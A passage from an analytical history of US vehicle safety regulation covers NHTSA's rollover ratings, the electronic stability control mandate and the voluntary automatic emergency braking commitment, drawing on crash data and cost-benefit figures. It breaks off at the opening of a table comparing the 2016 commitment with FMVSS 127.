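In April 1973 NHTSA announced it was considering a standard for vehicles in extreme avoidance manoeuvres, and all the manufacturers opposed it. General Motors argued that rollover resistance depended mainly on tyre grip, the height of the centre of gravity and the track width (the distance between the left and right wheels). It said that if the government had to act, it should tell buyers how models compared on height and width. NHTSA's researchers found untripped rollovers hard to predict and hard to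 produce on a test track, and the agency dropped the work in the late 1970s.

NHTSA's *Consumer Information Regulations; Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rollover Prevention* (2000) reports that Congressman Timothy Wirth petitioned in September 1986 for a minimum "static stability factor" of 1.2. The factor is the track width divided by twice the height of the centre of gravity, so low, wide vehicles score well. NHTSA refused in December 1987. It accepted that the factor could reasonably predict whether a vehicle already in a single-vehicle accident would roll over, but not whether the vehicle would get into such an accident.

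Consumers Union, which publishes *Consumer Reports*, filed a broader petition in June 1988. It asked for protection against "unreasonable risk of rollover" without proposing a particular remedy. NHTSA granted this petition and spent the next five years on research covering more than 100,000 single-vehicle rollovers.

The 1991 statute that made air bags compulsory also covered rollovers, but it gave NHTSA much more freedom on them. The agency had to open a rulemaking by the end of May 1992 and complete it within 26 months of the first notice. A decision not to issue a rule would count as completing it.

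### Why NHTSA stopped in 1994

NHTSA announced that decision in June 1994. Its analysts had recalculated the outcomes of 90,000 single-vehicle crashes from Michigan records as if each vehicle had been more stable, with the same driver and road. One requirement they examined used a tilt table, a platform that tips slowly sideways until the vehicle starts to fall. They estimated that a minimum angle of 46.4 degrees, equivalent to a static stability factor of about 1.18, would prevent 63 deaths and 61 serious injuries a year.

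The estimate was low partly because a vehicle that stays upright in a crash can still hit something, such as a tree. NHTSA assumed that preventing rollovers would reduce deaths in those crashes by 52 per cent and injuries by 25 per cent.

No full-size van and few, if any, fixed-roof compact SUVs could have met the standard, and between a third and a half of compact pickups, minivans and full-size SUVs would have failed. Raising a typical compact SUV's score by 10 per cent meant widening its track by nearly six inches or lowering its centre of gravity, which could reduce ground clearance. NHTSA decided that the benefits did not justify eliminating a popular type of vehicle. IIHS and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a lobbying group, asked NHTSA to reconsider, but it refused in June 1996.

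The 1994 notice also proposed that manufacturers label every new vehicle with a rollover score. That September Congress barred NHTSA from finalising the label until the agency had reviewed a National Academy of Sciences study of consumer safety information. By 2000 NHTSA preferred to add rollover ratings to NCAP, which it could do sooner. It would measure the vehicles itself and require nothing of manufacturers.

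Some people argued that NHTSA should set a minimum standard before rating vehicles. The agency replied that a standard lenient enough for small pickups and SUVs to pass would have very little benefit, and that writing one would only delay useful information. NHTSA chose ratings after ruling out any mandate strict enough to have much benefit, and did not present them as preparation for a mandate. Public Citizen, the consumer group that Joan Claybrook led after leaving NHTSA, objected that a rating system "will not require safer vehicles".

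### How the static stability factor became a star rating

When a vehicle slides sideways into a kerb, the force at its wheels tends to tip it over, and a higher centre of gravity gives that force more leverage. The vehicle's weight resists, with half the track width as its lever. A perfectly rigid vehicle starts to tip when its sideways acceleration in g exceeds the static stability factor (SSF):

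SSF = track width / (2 × height of centre of gravity)

Suppose a car has a 60-inch track and a centre of gravity 21 inches above the ground, while an SUV has a 58-inch track and a centre of gravity 27 inches above the ground. The car's factor is 60/42, or 1.43, and the SUV's is 58/54, or 1.07. The car would start to tip at 1.43 g and the SUV at 1.07 g.

To turn the factor into a probability, NHTSA used police reports on 226,117 single-vehicle crashes in six states, of which 45,574 involved a rollover. The reports covered 100 groups of vehicle models. The agency adjusted for differences in drivers, roads and state reporting practices, and fitted this curve:

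Risk of rollover in a single-vehicle crash = 13.28 × e^(−3.376 × SSF)

It then divided the curve into five bands for the 2001 model year:

| Stars | Risk of rollover in a single-vehicle crash | SSF |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Under 10% | 1.45 or more |
| 4 | 10% to under 20% | 1.25–1.44 |
| 3 | 20% to under 30% | 1.13–1.24 |
| 2 | 30% to under 40% | 1.04–1.12 |
| 1 | 40% or more | 1.03 or less |

The car in the example has a rollover risk of 11 per cent and earns four stars, while the SUV has a risk of 36 per cent and earns two. The rating does not cover how likely a vehicle is to have a single-vehicle crash, or how well it protects people if it rolls over.

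This curve is hard to reconcile with the small benefit NHTSA had predicted from a standard. If the SUV's factor rose by 10 per cent, from 1.07 to 1.18, its predicted risk would fall from 36 to 25 per cent, a reduction of almost a third. For the standard, NHTSA estimated the effect of stability separately for each class of vehicle, keeping that class's own drivers and roads, whereas for the ratings it assumed the same average drivers and roads for every vehicle. Both choices are defensible, but NHTSA used the estimate with the smaller benefit when rejecting a standard and the one with the larger benefit when promoting ratings.

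NHTSA also changed its view of what manufacturers could achieve. In 1994 it had treated the difficulty of making vehicles more stable as a reason not to require it. In 2000 manufacturers argued that they could not improve the static stability factor much without spoiling the features that people bought SUVs for. NHTSA pointed to a recent redesign of the Mitsubishi Montero, which lowered the centre of gravity by about two inches and widened the track while increasing ground clearance, and estimated that these changes were worth at least one star. It also noted that the Isuzu Rodeo, which was not based on a car, had scored among the best of ten SUVs measured in 1998.

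### Objections to a static measure

Several manufacturers and their main trade association, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, said the factor was too simple because it ignored tyres, suspension, anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control, then a new technology and later the main remedy for loss of control. NHTSA responded by quoting General Motors' 1973 comments, which called suspension and tyre stiffness secondary. The agency also argued that a vehicle's handling matters little once it has left the road and hit a ditch. That is a good answer for a rating of what happens during a crash, but good handling may keep a vehicle from leaving the road.

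The Alliance also argued that drivers and roads mattered far more than the vehicle. If young men drive pickups fast on rural roads, for example, their pickups may roll over often for reasons unrelated to design. NHTSA tested this by comparing how much of the variation in rollover rates between models each set of factors could explain:

| Factors in the statistical model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
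| Drivers and roads | 58% |
| Static stability factor | 73% |
| Both | 88% |

All three models also adjusted for differences between states. The figures overlap because different kinds of driver favour different kinds of vehicle, but the factor still explained much that drivers and roads did not.

The Alliance's study attributed only 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in rollovers to the static stability factor. Its low-risk comparison group consisted of collisions with pedestrians, animals and parked vehicles, in which there was usually nothing to trip the vehicle. Removing hazards such as ditches reduces rollovers more than widening a vehicle does, but knowing this doesn't help a buyer choose between vehicles. NHTSA observed that the same method could make seat belts look almost useless.

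The industry had a better argument about the shape of the curve. It recommended logistic regression, which analyses individual crashes instead of averages for each model and can account for combinations such as a drunk driver on a bend. When NHTSA tried this, it got a flatter curve. To keep the 10 and 40 per cent thresholds, it would have had to require a factor of 1.51 for five stars and give one star only at 1.01 or below, which would have left almost no vehicles with either rating. NHTSA kept its original curve, partly because the round percentages were easier to explain and partly because it believed manufacturers were already designing for the proposed thresholds. Both curves ranked the vehicles in the same order, but the percentages beside the stars were less certain than they looked, since the risk at the five-star threshold was about 12 per cent on the logistic curve instead of 10.

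Congress also asked for an outside review. The National Academies' *Summary, Major Findings, and Recommendations for a Future Approach* addressed whether the factor was scientifically valid and whether it gave the public useful information. The reviewers accepted it as a sound measure but recommended using a logistic model and adding driving tests. By 2005, GAO described the ratings as based on a logistic model.

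### The TREAD Act and the fishhook test

NHTSA proposed the ratings on June 1, 2000. Later that year, Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act in response to what Claybrook describes as hundreds of deaths in rollover-prone Ford Explorers with defective Firestone tyres. The Act became law on November 1 and gave NHTSA two years to develop a dynamic rollover test, which uses a moving vehicle, and to decide how best to publish the results.

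The Act required a test for consumer information but did not set a pass mark. IIHS, Consumers Union and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety had told NHTSA that ratings were not enough and that it should write a standard based on a driving test. Consumers Union (2013) still supported the agency's plan to rate vehicles on a combination of driving tests and the static factor.

NHTSA had already looked for a suitable manoeuvre. In the double lane change that Consumers Union used, a driver swerves around an obstacle and back between traffic cones. The agency rejected it because drivers steered differently on each run once the vehicle was near its limit. It preferred tests that a machine could repeat, and eventually chose the "fishhook", which Toyota had developed. A programmable controller turns the steering wheel sharply one way and then the other, as a driver might when overcorrecting after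 drifting off the road. Sensors detect whether the wheels lift off the ground.

From model year 2004, NHTSA combined the fishhook result with the static factor in a single rating. The agency said in its *Notices and Final Rules* that the change "will not place regulatory requirements on vehicle manufacturers".

The new test could do little to change a vehicle's rating. When NHTSA tested 12 vehicles in driving manoeuvres in 1998, only those with low static scores lifted two wheels, so a bad result mostly confirmed what the static factor had already shown. The fishhook reproduces untripped rollovers, which make up only about one in 20 rollovers. A vehicle that skids or spins early in the manoeuvre may also never lift its wheels, even if a ditch would tip it over easily. For these reasons the static factor remained part of the rating.

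Requests for a standard continued. In September 2010, Michael Schramm, who had applied for a patent on a rollover-prevention device, petitioned NHTSA for a rule that would stop drivers from steering a vehicle into a rollover at any speed. NHTSA denied the petition in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Denial of Petition for Rulemaking*.

### Roof strength

NCAP did not rate how well vehicles protected people once they had rolled over, and GAO suggested in 2005 that it should. A federal standard on roof strength, FMVSS 216, had existed since 1971. In its test, a machine pressed a flat plate against one front corner of the roof. A car's roof had to resist a force of 1.5 times the car's unloaded weight, up to 5,000 pounds, before the plate had moved five inches. The standard did not cover SUVs, vans or pickups until model year 1995.

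In 2005 Congress ordered NHTSA to issue standards on preventing rollovers and on protecting people in them. The agency upgraded FMVSS 216 in 2009. Vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 6,000 pounds now had to withstand three times their unloaded weight, and heavier ones, up to 10,000 pounds, had to withstand 1.5 times. Both sides of the roof had to pass. IIHS began rating roofs the same year with a similar test, but demanded more for its top rating:

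| Requirement | Strength-to-weight ratio | Force on a car weighing 3,500 lb |
|---|---|---|
| Original FMVSS 216 | 1.5, up to 5,000 lb | 5,000 lb |
| FMVSS 216 as upgraded in 2009 | 3.0 | 10,500 lb |
| IIHS "acceptable" | 3.25 | 11,375 lb |
| IIHS "good" | 4.0 | 14,000 lb |

The IIHS rating gave manufacturers a reason to exceed the new legal minimum, and to do so before its phase-in began in September 2012. But the rating did not prompt the new minimum, because Congress had ordered NHTSA to act, four years before IIHS issued its first roof ratings.

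### Did the ratings reduce rollover deaths?

Claybrook credits the dynamic test with a large reduction in rollover deaths. In a speech published by NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, she said manufacturers "got the message" from the TREAD Act and rollover deaths fell by almost one-third within ten years. That would be more than 3,000 fewer deaths a year, based on her starting figure of about 10,000.

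Vehicles became more stable, and ratings probably played some part. NHTSA reported in January 2001 that manufacturers had generally improved vehicles that would have earned one star, bringing the current versions up to two. But most of that work came before the first ratings. Car-based SUVs, which are lower and more stable than truck-based ones, were also gaining popularity before buyers had any official rollover scores. Ratings using a dynamic test began only in model year 2004, and many vehicles on the road in 2010 were older.

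The size of the drop is another reason for doubt. NHTSA had predicted that a mandatory minimum would prevent 63 deaths a year. Even ten times that number would be only about a fifth of the reduction Claybrook describes. A large shift from truck-based to car-based SUVs could have prevented more deaths than that minimum, but buyers had other reasons to switch, such as comfort and fuel economy.

Greater seat belt use could also have had a large effect. NHTSA estimated that wearing a belt reduced a person's chance of dying in a rollover by about 75 per cent. In 1999, 8,345 people died in single-vehicle rollovers, four-fifths of them unbelted. If one in ten of those unbelted people had worn a belt, about 500 would have survived (8,345 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75). Electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid the skids that often lead to rollovers, also became more common in new vehicles during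 the decade.

Federal records show that deaths among people in cars and light trucks fell by roughly 30 per cent between 2000 and 2010 across all kinds of crashes. Rollover deaths fell at about the same rate, although ratings aimed at rollovers should have made them fall faster.

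## Electronic stability control: sold first, required later

Electronic stability control (ESC) prevents rollovers mainly by keeping vehicles on the road, a benefit that NHTSA's rollover ratings did not measure. American buyers could get ESC from 1997, ten years before NHTSA issued a rule requiring it in all new light vehicles. By then manufacturers already planned to install it in most of the vehicles they sold. The rule's effect depends on how many vehicles would have had ESC without it.

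### How the system works

Drivers learn to steer in ordinary conditions, where the car turns in proportion to the steering wheel. On dry pavement, the car stops responding this way at about half a g of sideways acceleration. If the rear tyres lose grip first, the car rotates too much and spins out, and if the front tyres lose grip first, it rotates too little and keeps going straight. An expert can sometimes stop a spin by briefly steering the other way, but few people manage this in a panic.

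NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007), the final rule, explains how ESC corrects both problems. Sensors measure the car's speed and the angle of the steering wheel, which together show where the driver wants to go. Other sensors measure the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis. For a car that is following a curve properly, these quantities have a fixed relationship:

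Yaw rate = sideways acceleration / speed

At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the car should rotate 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, per second. If the sensor reads 18 degrees per second, the rear is sliding out. If the car rotates more slowly than it should for the steering angle, the front is sliding.

The computer then turns the car by braking one wheel. In a left-hand curve, it stops a spin by braking the right front wheel, which pulls the nose back to the right. If the car is running wide, it brakes the left rear wheel, which pulls the nose into the curve. Most systems also cut engine power. Braking works better than steering here because steering further has very little effect when the tyres are close to their limit of grip.

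ESC cannot increase the tires' grip, so a car that enters a bend much too fast will still leave the road, though without spinning. The system also does nothing for a driver who has fallen asleep.

### From luxury cars to 29 per cent of the market

Mercedes-Benz and BMW introduced ESC in the United States on some of their 1997 models. Sales abroad had probably begun about two years earlier, since the supplier Bosch published a review of ten years of its system in 2005. Mercedes had made ESC standard on all but one of its models by 2000, and BMW on all of its models by 2001. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007), the study of costs and benefits behind the rule, gives the figures for the whole market:

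| Model year | New light vehicles with ESC | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10% | Estimate |
| 2006 | 29% | Estimate |
| 2011 | 71% | Manufacturers' plans in summer 2006 |
| 2012 | 100% | Required by the rule, with minor exceptions |

Price and inconsistent naming held back electronic stability control (ESC). NHTSA put the cost at $479 per vehicle, of which $368 was for anti-lock brakes, which supply much of the hardware, and $111 was for the rest. Manufacturers sold ESC under many names, including StabiliTrak, AdvanceTrac and Vehicle Skid Control, and Consumers Union complained that shoppers did not know what to ask for.

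### The studies of 2004 and 2006

Two American studies in autumn 2004 showed how well ESC worked on real roads. NHTSA published its first results in September. Its analysts compared crashes of models that had gained standard ESC with crashes of earlier versions of the same models without it. They expected ESC to prevent single-vehicle crashes, and used multi-vehicle crashes as a control group to account for differences in how many cars were on the road and how far people drove them.

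The passenger-car figures, from five states, were:

| | Single-vehicle crashes | Multi-vehicle crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Without ESC | 1,483 | 19,444 |
| With ESC | 699 | 14,090 |

If ESC had made no difference, single-vehicle crashes would have fallen in the same proportion as the others, to about 1,075. The actual number, 699, was 35 per cent lower (1 − (699/1,483)/(14,090/19,444)). For SUVs the reduction was 67 per cent.

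In October IIHS reported that ESC reduced single-vehicle crashes by 41 per cent and fatal ones by 56 per cent. *Effect of ESC (electronic stability control) on tree and pole impacts* (Viano, Parenteau and Teoh, 2024) reports that within a month American manufacturers announced plans to make ESC standard on their SUVs. Teoh works for IIHS, and NHTSA had published its own results only weeks before the institute did, so the announcements can't be credited to IIHS alone. But the timing suggests that published evidence influenced manufacturers before the law required ESC. That evidence came from crash records, not from star ratings or laboratory tests.

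NHTSA repeated its study in 2006 with data from seven states and a stricter control group. This time it compared the crashes that ESC might prevent with crashes that it almost certainly could not, such as those in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. The rule relied on these results:

| Type of crash | Reduction in cars | Reduction in SUVs |
|---|---|---|
| All single-vehicle crashes | 34% | 59% |
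| Single-vehicle rollovers | 71% | 84% |
| Fatal single-vehicle crashes | 35% | 67% |
| Fatal single-vehicle rollovers | 69% | 88% |

Single-vehicle crashes here exclude collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the first row are 20 to 46 per cent for cars and 47 to 68 per cent for SUVs, so even the lower bounds are substantial.

The main weakness was the choice of vehicles. Mercedes and BMW models made up 61 per cent of the cars in the first study, and even the second included no pickups or minivans. Comparing each model with its earlier version reduces the effect of differences between luxury-car owners and other drivers, but it cannot show that ESC would work equally well in a cheap pickup. The SUV sample was also small, with only 47 fatal single-vehicle crashes among SUVs with ESC.

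Experiments at the University of Iowa supported the crash data. In a driving simulator, 120 ordinary drivers faced a car backing into their lane, a bend that tightened unexpectedly and a sudden gust of wind. They lost control in 50 of 179 runs without ESC and in 6 of 179 with it, a reduction of 88 per cent. In a second experiment, on simulated wet pavement, drivers lost control in 38 per cent of events without ESC and 2 per cent with it. The number of crashes did not differ significantly, however, and drivers who kept control could still fail to steer around the obstacle.

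### What Congress ordered, and what NCAP contributed

In August 2005 Congress told NHTSA to set performance requirements that would reduce rollovers, consistent with "stability enhancing technologies". The agency had to propose a rule by October 1, 2006, and issue a final one by April 1, 2009. The requirements would cover vehicles with a gross weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds. Congress did not name ESC, but NHTSA had already identified it as the most effective such technology. The agency published its proposal in September 2006 and the final rule in April 2007, two years before the deadline.

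NCAP played only an indirect part. NHTSA added rollover ratings to the programme in 2001 and credited them with leading manufacturers to widen the track of many SUVs. But the *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* notes that this benefit was partly offset because buyers continued to want ground clearance and carrying capacity. NHTSA began looking at ESC because changes to a vehicle's shape could not solve the whole problem.

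The ratings also gave manufacturers little reason to install ESC, because it could not improve a vehicle's rating much. ESC could help a vehicle in the fishhook test, but few real rollovers resemble that test. NHTSA stated that the rollover rating could not measure ESC's main benefit, which is to keep the vehicle on the road. The ratings therefore did not provide the test for the new standard.

### What FMVSS 126 requires

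The new standard, FMVSS 126, combines a list of equipment with a driving test. NHTSA took the definition of ESC mainly from a 2004 document by the Society of Automotive Engineers, much as its first standards had borrowed from the society in 1967. The system must:

- brake each of the four wheels individually to correct the vehicle's heading;
- use a computer that continually adjusts its response to limit both spinning and ploughing;
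- measure the yaw rate, estimate how far the vehicle is sliding sideways, and monitor the driver's steering;
- reduce engine power when necessary;
- work at all speeds above 15 km/h (9.3 mph), except in reverse.

Two suppliers, BorgWarner and Delphi, objected to the list of equipment. They wanted NHTSA to set a required result and let companies meet it in other ways, such as with computer-controlled steering. NHTSA replied that manufacturers tune ESC over weeks of testing in hundreds of conditions, including on ice, which changes by the minute and so cannot give repeatable results. It said a manufacturer could tune a car without ESC to pass one or two published tests and leave it unsafe everywhere else. NHTSA cited the government's 1998 settlement with seven diesel-engine manufacturers over engines that met emissions standards in the laboratory but not on the highway.

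The driving test uses a manoeuvre called the "sine with dwell", which NHTSA chose from 12 candidates. The vehicle coasts at 50 mph while a machine turns the steering wheel one way, then the other, holds it there briefly and returns it to straight ahead. The machine repeats this with increasingly large steering angles, and most vehicles without ESC spin out.

The car's yaw rate, or how fast it is rotating, must be no more than 35 per cent of its peak one second after the steering is straight again, and no more than 20 per cent after 1.75 seconds. A car that hardly responded to the steering would pass this part easily, so the standard also requires the vehicle to move at least six feet sideways within 1.07 seconds of the start of the manoeuvre, or five feet if it is rated above 7,716 pounds.

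The test covers only spinning because NHTSA had no practical, repeatable test for ploughing, and developing one would have taken several more years. For ploughing, the agency instead required the equipment needed to counter it and let its compliance staff ask manufacturers for diagrams and explanations of how their systems worked. IIHS supported combining a definition with a test but advised the agency to keep checking that new systems were effective.

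Manufacturers had to fit complying systems to a rising share of their vehicles:

| Vehicles built from | Proposed share, 2006 | Final share, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 30% | 55% |
| September 2009 | 60% | 75% |
| September 2010 | 90% | 95% |
| September 2011 | 100% | 100% |

A manufacturer that exceeded its share early could count the surplus towards later years of the phase-in. Manufacturers could also include a switch to turn ESC off, for instance to free a car stuck in sand, but ESC had to come back on the next time the driver started the car.

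### How many lives did the rule add?

NHTSA estimated that ESC would save between 5,319 and 9,611 lives a year once every light vehicle on the road had it. It credited the rule with only 1,547 to 2,534 of those lives, or 26 to 29 per cent, and attributed the rest to vehicles that manufacturers already planned to equip. Both estimates are for a distant year, because old cars without ESC would stay on the road long after 2011.

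The ranges are wide because NHTSA lacked data on pickups and minivans. For the low estimates, it assumed that ESC worked no better in light trucks than in cars. For the high estimates, it applied the SUV results to all light trucks.

The costs are calculated from the same baseline. With sales of 17 million vehicles a year, raising the share with ESC from 71 to 100 per cent meant adding it to about 4.9 million vehicles at $111 each, or $547 million. Fitting anti-lock brakes to the 1.2 million new vehicles (about 7 per cent) that would have lacked them added $438 million, at $368 each. The total is $985 million a year, or $58 per vehicle sold. GAO's *Department of Transportation, National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), a short review for Congress, repeats these figures and adds that NHTSA expected the rule to prevent between 67,466 and 90,807 crashes a year.

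All of this depends on the 71 per cent figure, which came from the manufacturers. In April 2006 NHTSA asked seven of them how many vehicles they planned to equip with ESC. The six that replied made about 87 per cent of new light vehicles. Congress had ordered a rule the previous August, so the manufacturers already knew one was coming, and nobody can tell how much of the planned increase was preparation for it.

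The earlier growth is better evidence of what the market would have done. Manufacturers had chosen most of the equipment for 2006 models before Congress acted, and the share with stability control had already risen from 10 to 29 per cent in three model years. At that pace it would have reached about 61 per cent by 2011 (29 + 5 × 19/3), ten points below what manufacturers planned. They may have planned for more because they expected the rule. But new equipment often spreads faster once it moves beyond luxury cars, and manufacturers had already announced their SUV plans in late 2004.

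The 71 per cent could also be too low. On September 13, 2006, five days before NHTSA published its proposal, Ford announced that ESC would be standard on all its light vehicles by model year 2010. Companies that wanted a slow phase-in also had some reason to give NHTSA cautious plans. Viano and colleagues go further and write that essentially all light vehicles had ESC by model year 2009, so the phase-in came "after the fact". They give no figures by model year to support this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2006 plans.

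A simple calculation shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It multiplies NHTSA's estimate for a fully equipped fleet by the share of vehicles that would otherwise have lacked ESC:

| Share with ESC if there had been no rule | Lives saved by the rule each year |
|---|---|
| 29% (no growth after 2006) | 3,800–6,800 |
| 61% (growth at the 2003–06 pace) | 2,100–3,700 |
| 71% (manufacturers' plans) | 1,500–2,800 |
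| 90% | 500–1,000 |
| 100% | 0 |

NHTSA's upper figure of 2,534 is a little lower than the 2,800 here, probably because cars made up a large part of the vehicles still without ESC, and ESC prevents a smaller share of fatal crashes in cars than in SUVs.

The scenario in the bottom row is unlikely. A manufacturer can earn good publicity by making ESC standard on its SUVs, but it has less reason to add up to $479 to the cost of its cheapest car. NHTSA gave the high cost as its reason for thinking a mandate was necessary. Even if ESC adoption had stalled at 90 per cent, the rule would have saved at least 500 lives a year.

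### The objection that the rule only ratified the market

The rule met little opposition from manufacturers. The strongest criticism came from safety groups, who thought it required too little. Public Citizen told NHTSA that the proposal would "ratify the status quo". When the final rule came out, Claybrook (2007), in *New Rule for Electronic Stability Control Shortchanges Drivers, Consumers*, called the required system "less sophisticated than every ESC system currently installed". She wanted the rule to include a test for understeer (ploughing) and a requirement for roll stability control, which brakes the outer front wheel when a vehicle starts to tip. She also argued that NHTSA had overstated the benefits by basing its estimates on better systems than the rule required.

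None of the vehicles in NHTSA's crash study had roll stability control or computer-controlled steering, so those features could not have produced the benefits it found. Most of the vehicles did have engine control, which the proposal had left out, and the agency added it to the final rule after the safety groups complained. NHTSA also had no data showing that roll stability control saved lives, and it was worried because the system briefly turned the vehicle away from where the driver was steering. The 1966 Act requires a standard to meet a safety need, which is hard to demonstrate for equipment that has just gone on sale.

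Claybrook's claim about the technology was better supported. NHTSA itself reported that the vast majority of 2006 systems already met both the definition and the test. The definition excluded older systems that braked only the front wheels, but manufacturers had stopped making those. Consumers Union, which had tested 179 vehicles with ESC since 1998, found that quality varied considerably and wanted the standard to follow the best performers. But as GAO noted, the law treats federal standards as minimums.

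NHTSA also designed the phase-in around manufacturers' existing plans, so that no company would have to put ESC in a model unless it already planned to offer it there, at least as an option. With credits for early compliance, most manufacturers could meet the first two years' targets without changing their plans.

So the rule largely required technology that already existed, but it extended that technology to more vehicles. It made ESC standard for buyers who would not have chosen it or been able to afford it as an option, and it stopped manufacturers from later dropping ESC to save money. The critics feared that companies would remove features the standard did not require. NHTSA thought this highly unlikely for the protection against ploughing, because every system already had the necessary parts, but it could not be sure without a test.

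### Truck tractors

ESC spread more slowly in heavy vehicles than in light ones. FMVSS 126 covers only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds, and NHTSA issued a separate standard, FMVSS 136, for truck tractors and large buses in 2015. The agency expected that, without the rule, only 34 per cent of new truck tractors would have ESC in 2018. The mandate therefore had to cover the other 66 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for light vehicles.

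Electronic stability control spread quickly among passenger vehicles without a mandate, but not among truck tractors. The comparison is imperfect because freight companies and families choose vehicles differently, and the engineering differs too. But neither NCAP nor IIHS publishes crash ratings for truck tractors, and tractor manufacturers did not face the publicity that surrounded SUV rollovers.

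### Deaths since the rule

Kahane's tally of lives saved by vehicle technology ends in 2012, when ESC had only just become universal in new light vehicles. Viano and colleagues looked at a longer period, using federal records of deaths in collisions with trees and poles from 1990 to 2020. Cars often hit these after skidding off the road, so ESC should have a large effect. Dividing their death counts by the number of registered vehicles in each year gives these rates:

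| Model years | ESC | Deaths in pole crashes per million vehicles a year | Deaths in tree crashes per million vehicles a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1989 | No | 6.9 | 18.1 |
| 1990–2002 | Treated as none | 5.8 | 18.9 |
| 2003–2009 | Some | 3.7 | 13.9 |
| 2010–2020 | Nearly all | 2.0 | 7.5 |

Between the second group and the last, the death rate fell by 65 per cent for crashes into poles and 60 per cent for crashes into trees. At the older rates, the vehicles of 2010–2020 would have had about 21,100 such deaths by the end of 2020, roughly 13,000 more than the actual 8,137.

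ESC cannot account for all of this. The newer vehicles also had side air bags and stronger structures, and none was much more than ten years old when the data ended, whereas many of the older ones had been on the road for far longer. Other improvements had an effect in pole crashes, where the rate of involvement fell by only 36 per cent, much less than the death rate, so the crashes that still happened were also less deadly. For tree crashes, involvement fell by 61 per cent, almost exactly as much as deaths, as one would expect if the main change was that fewer cars left the road.

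The timing also suggests that ESC reduced deaths in tree crashes. The death rate in these crashes hardly changed between the first two groups, even though cars gained air bags in those years. It began to fall only with the models that introduced ESC to the wider market. The figures do not distinguish vehicles that had ESC because of the rule from those that would have had it anyway.

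## Automatic emergency braking: a voluntary commitment and a contested mandate

Manufacturers were already adding electronic stability control to their cars when NHTSA required it. They went further with automatic emergency braking (AEB) in 2016, when 20 of them made a joint public commitment to put it in nearly all their new light vehicles. By 2026 all 20 had done so. Meanwhile, Congress had ordered a binding standard, and the version NHTSA issued in 2024 requires far more than the manufacturers had promised. Their trade association has sued to overturn it, and NHTSA now proposes to delay it by two years.

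An AEB system monitors the road ahead with sensors such as cameras and radar, and applies the brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked. Forward collision warning only alerts the driver. Pedestrian AEB also responds to people on foot.

### What manufacturers promised in 2016

NHTSA and IIHS brokered the commitment, and its signatories included Ford, General Motors, Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai and Tesla. They promised a fairly basic system. NHTSA's 2019 progress report described the commitment as putting low-speed AEB with forward collision warning on virtually all new passenger vehicles by September 1, 2022. A year later NHTSA gave the deadline as August 31, 2023. The two dates are probably the start and end of the same production year, because the agency counted vehicles from September to August. Pickups and vans with a gross weight rating between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds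 had until 2026.

Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes-Benz had met the target by 2019. By 2020 ten manufacturers were installing AEB in every new passenger vehicle. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that by late 2023 all 20 had it in at least 95 per cent of their vehicles. Only five of the 20 sell the heavier pickups and vans in the United States, and Stellantis was the last of the five to finish, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). Stellantis reported installing AEB in every such vehicle it built between September 2025 and August 2026.

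Full compliance is impressive for a promise that carried no legal penalty. NHTSA's progress reports named companies that were ahead of schedule, which made it easy to see who was missing. Manufacturers that finished after November 2021 also knew that a law was coming, because Congress had ordered a standard that month. Ten had finished by 2020, before that order, but some of them might have installed AEB without any commitment, just as Mercedes-Benz and BMW had made stability control standard on nearly all their models years before anyone required it. The voluntary baseline for AEB, meaning the share of vehicles that would have had it without a rule, was very high by 2023, but nobody can say how much of it the commitment produced.

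### Was the commitment faster than a rule?

Consumer groups objected that the commitment displaced a binding rule. Its sponsors replied that it would get AEB into cars sooner.

The 2016 voluntary commitment reached new vehicles no faster than the stability control mandate did. The stability control rule covered all new light vehicles six years after Congress ordered it. The commitment took six to seven years to reach nearly all lighter vehicles and ten to reach the heavier ones.

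But NHTSA had issued the stability control rule two years before its deadline, and it has rarely been as prompt since. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* summarises the agency's record from a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules, and by 2022 the agency had issued six, all late. A broader count in December 2024 found that 38 of the 57 rules ordered in the transport laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021 were complete.

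Congress ordered one of the missing rules, on truck tyres, in 2012 and set a deadline of October 2015. NHTSA proposed tougher endurance tests, a new high-speed test and labels showing a tyre's maximum speed, but more than ten years after the deadline it had not issued a final rule. Land Line, a truckers' magazine published by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, calls the rule relatively uncontroversial. NHTSA's staff has fallen by 30 per cent from its 2024 peak and its funding by 7 per cent.

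A rule on AEB begun in 2016 would have been added to this backlog, so the sponsors had good reason to expect a promise to work faster. The backlog also weakens the consumer groups' argument. NHTSA did not propose an AEB standard for cars until 2023, as one would expect if the commitment had reduced the pressure on the agency, but it was also years late with rules on which the industry had made no promise.

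The groups' argument about what a promise could guarantee was stronger. Counting the vehicles that have AEB does not show how well the systems work. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* points out that nearly all new vehicles have some form of AEB, but many systems do not brake reliably at higher speeds or protect pedestrians at night. A manufacturer could keep its promise and still sell a car with either weakness.

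### What the law requires

The requirement for an AEB standard first appeared in a 2020 bill, the 21st Century Smart Cars Act, and Congress enacted it in the infrastructure law of November 2021. The law required the Department of Transportation to set minimum performance standards for crash avoidance technology and let it choose the compliance date. In 2023 NHTSA proposed giving manufacturers three years to comply. The final rule, FMVSS 127, came out in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029, more than five years. Small manufacturers and companies that finish or modify other firms' vehicles got another year.

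The standard covers new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds, the same range as the commitment, but it requires much more of them:

| | 2016 commitment | FMVSS 127, as issued in 2024 |
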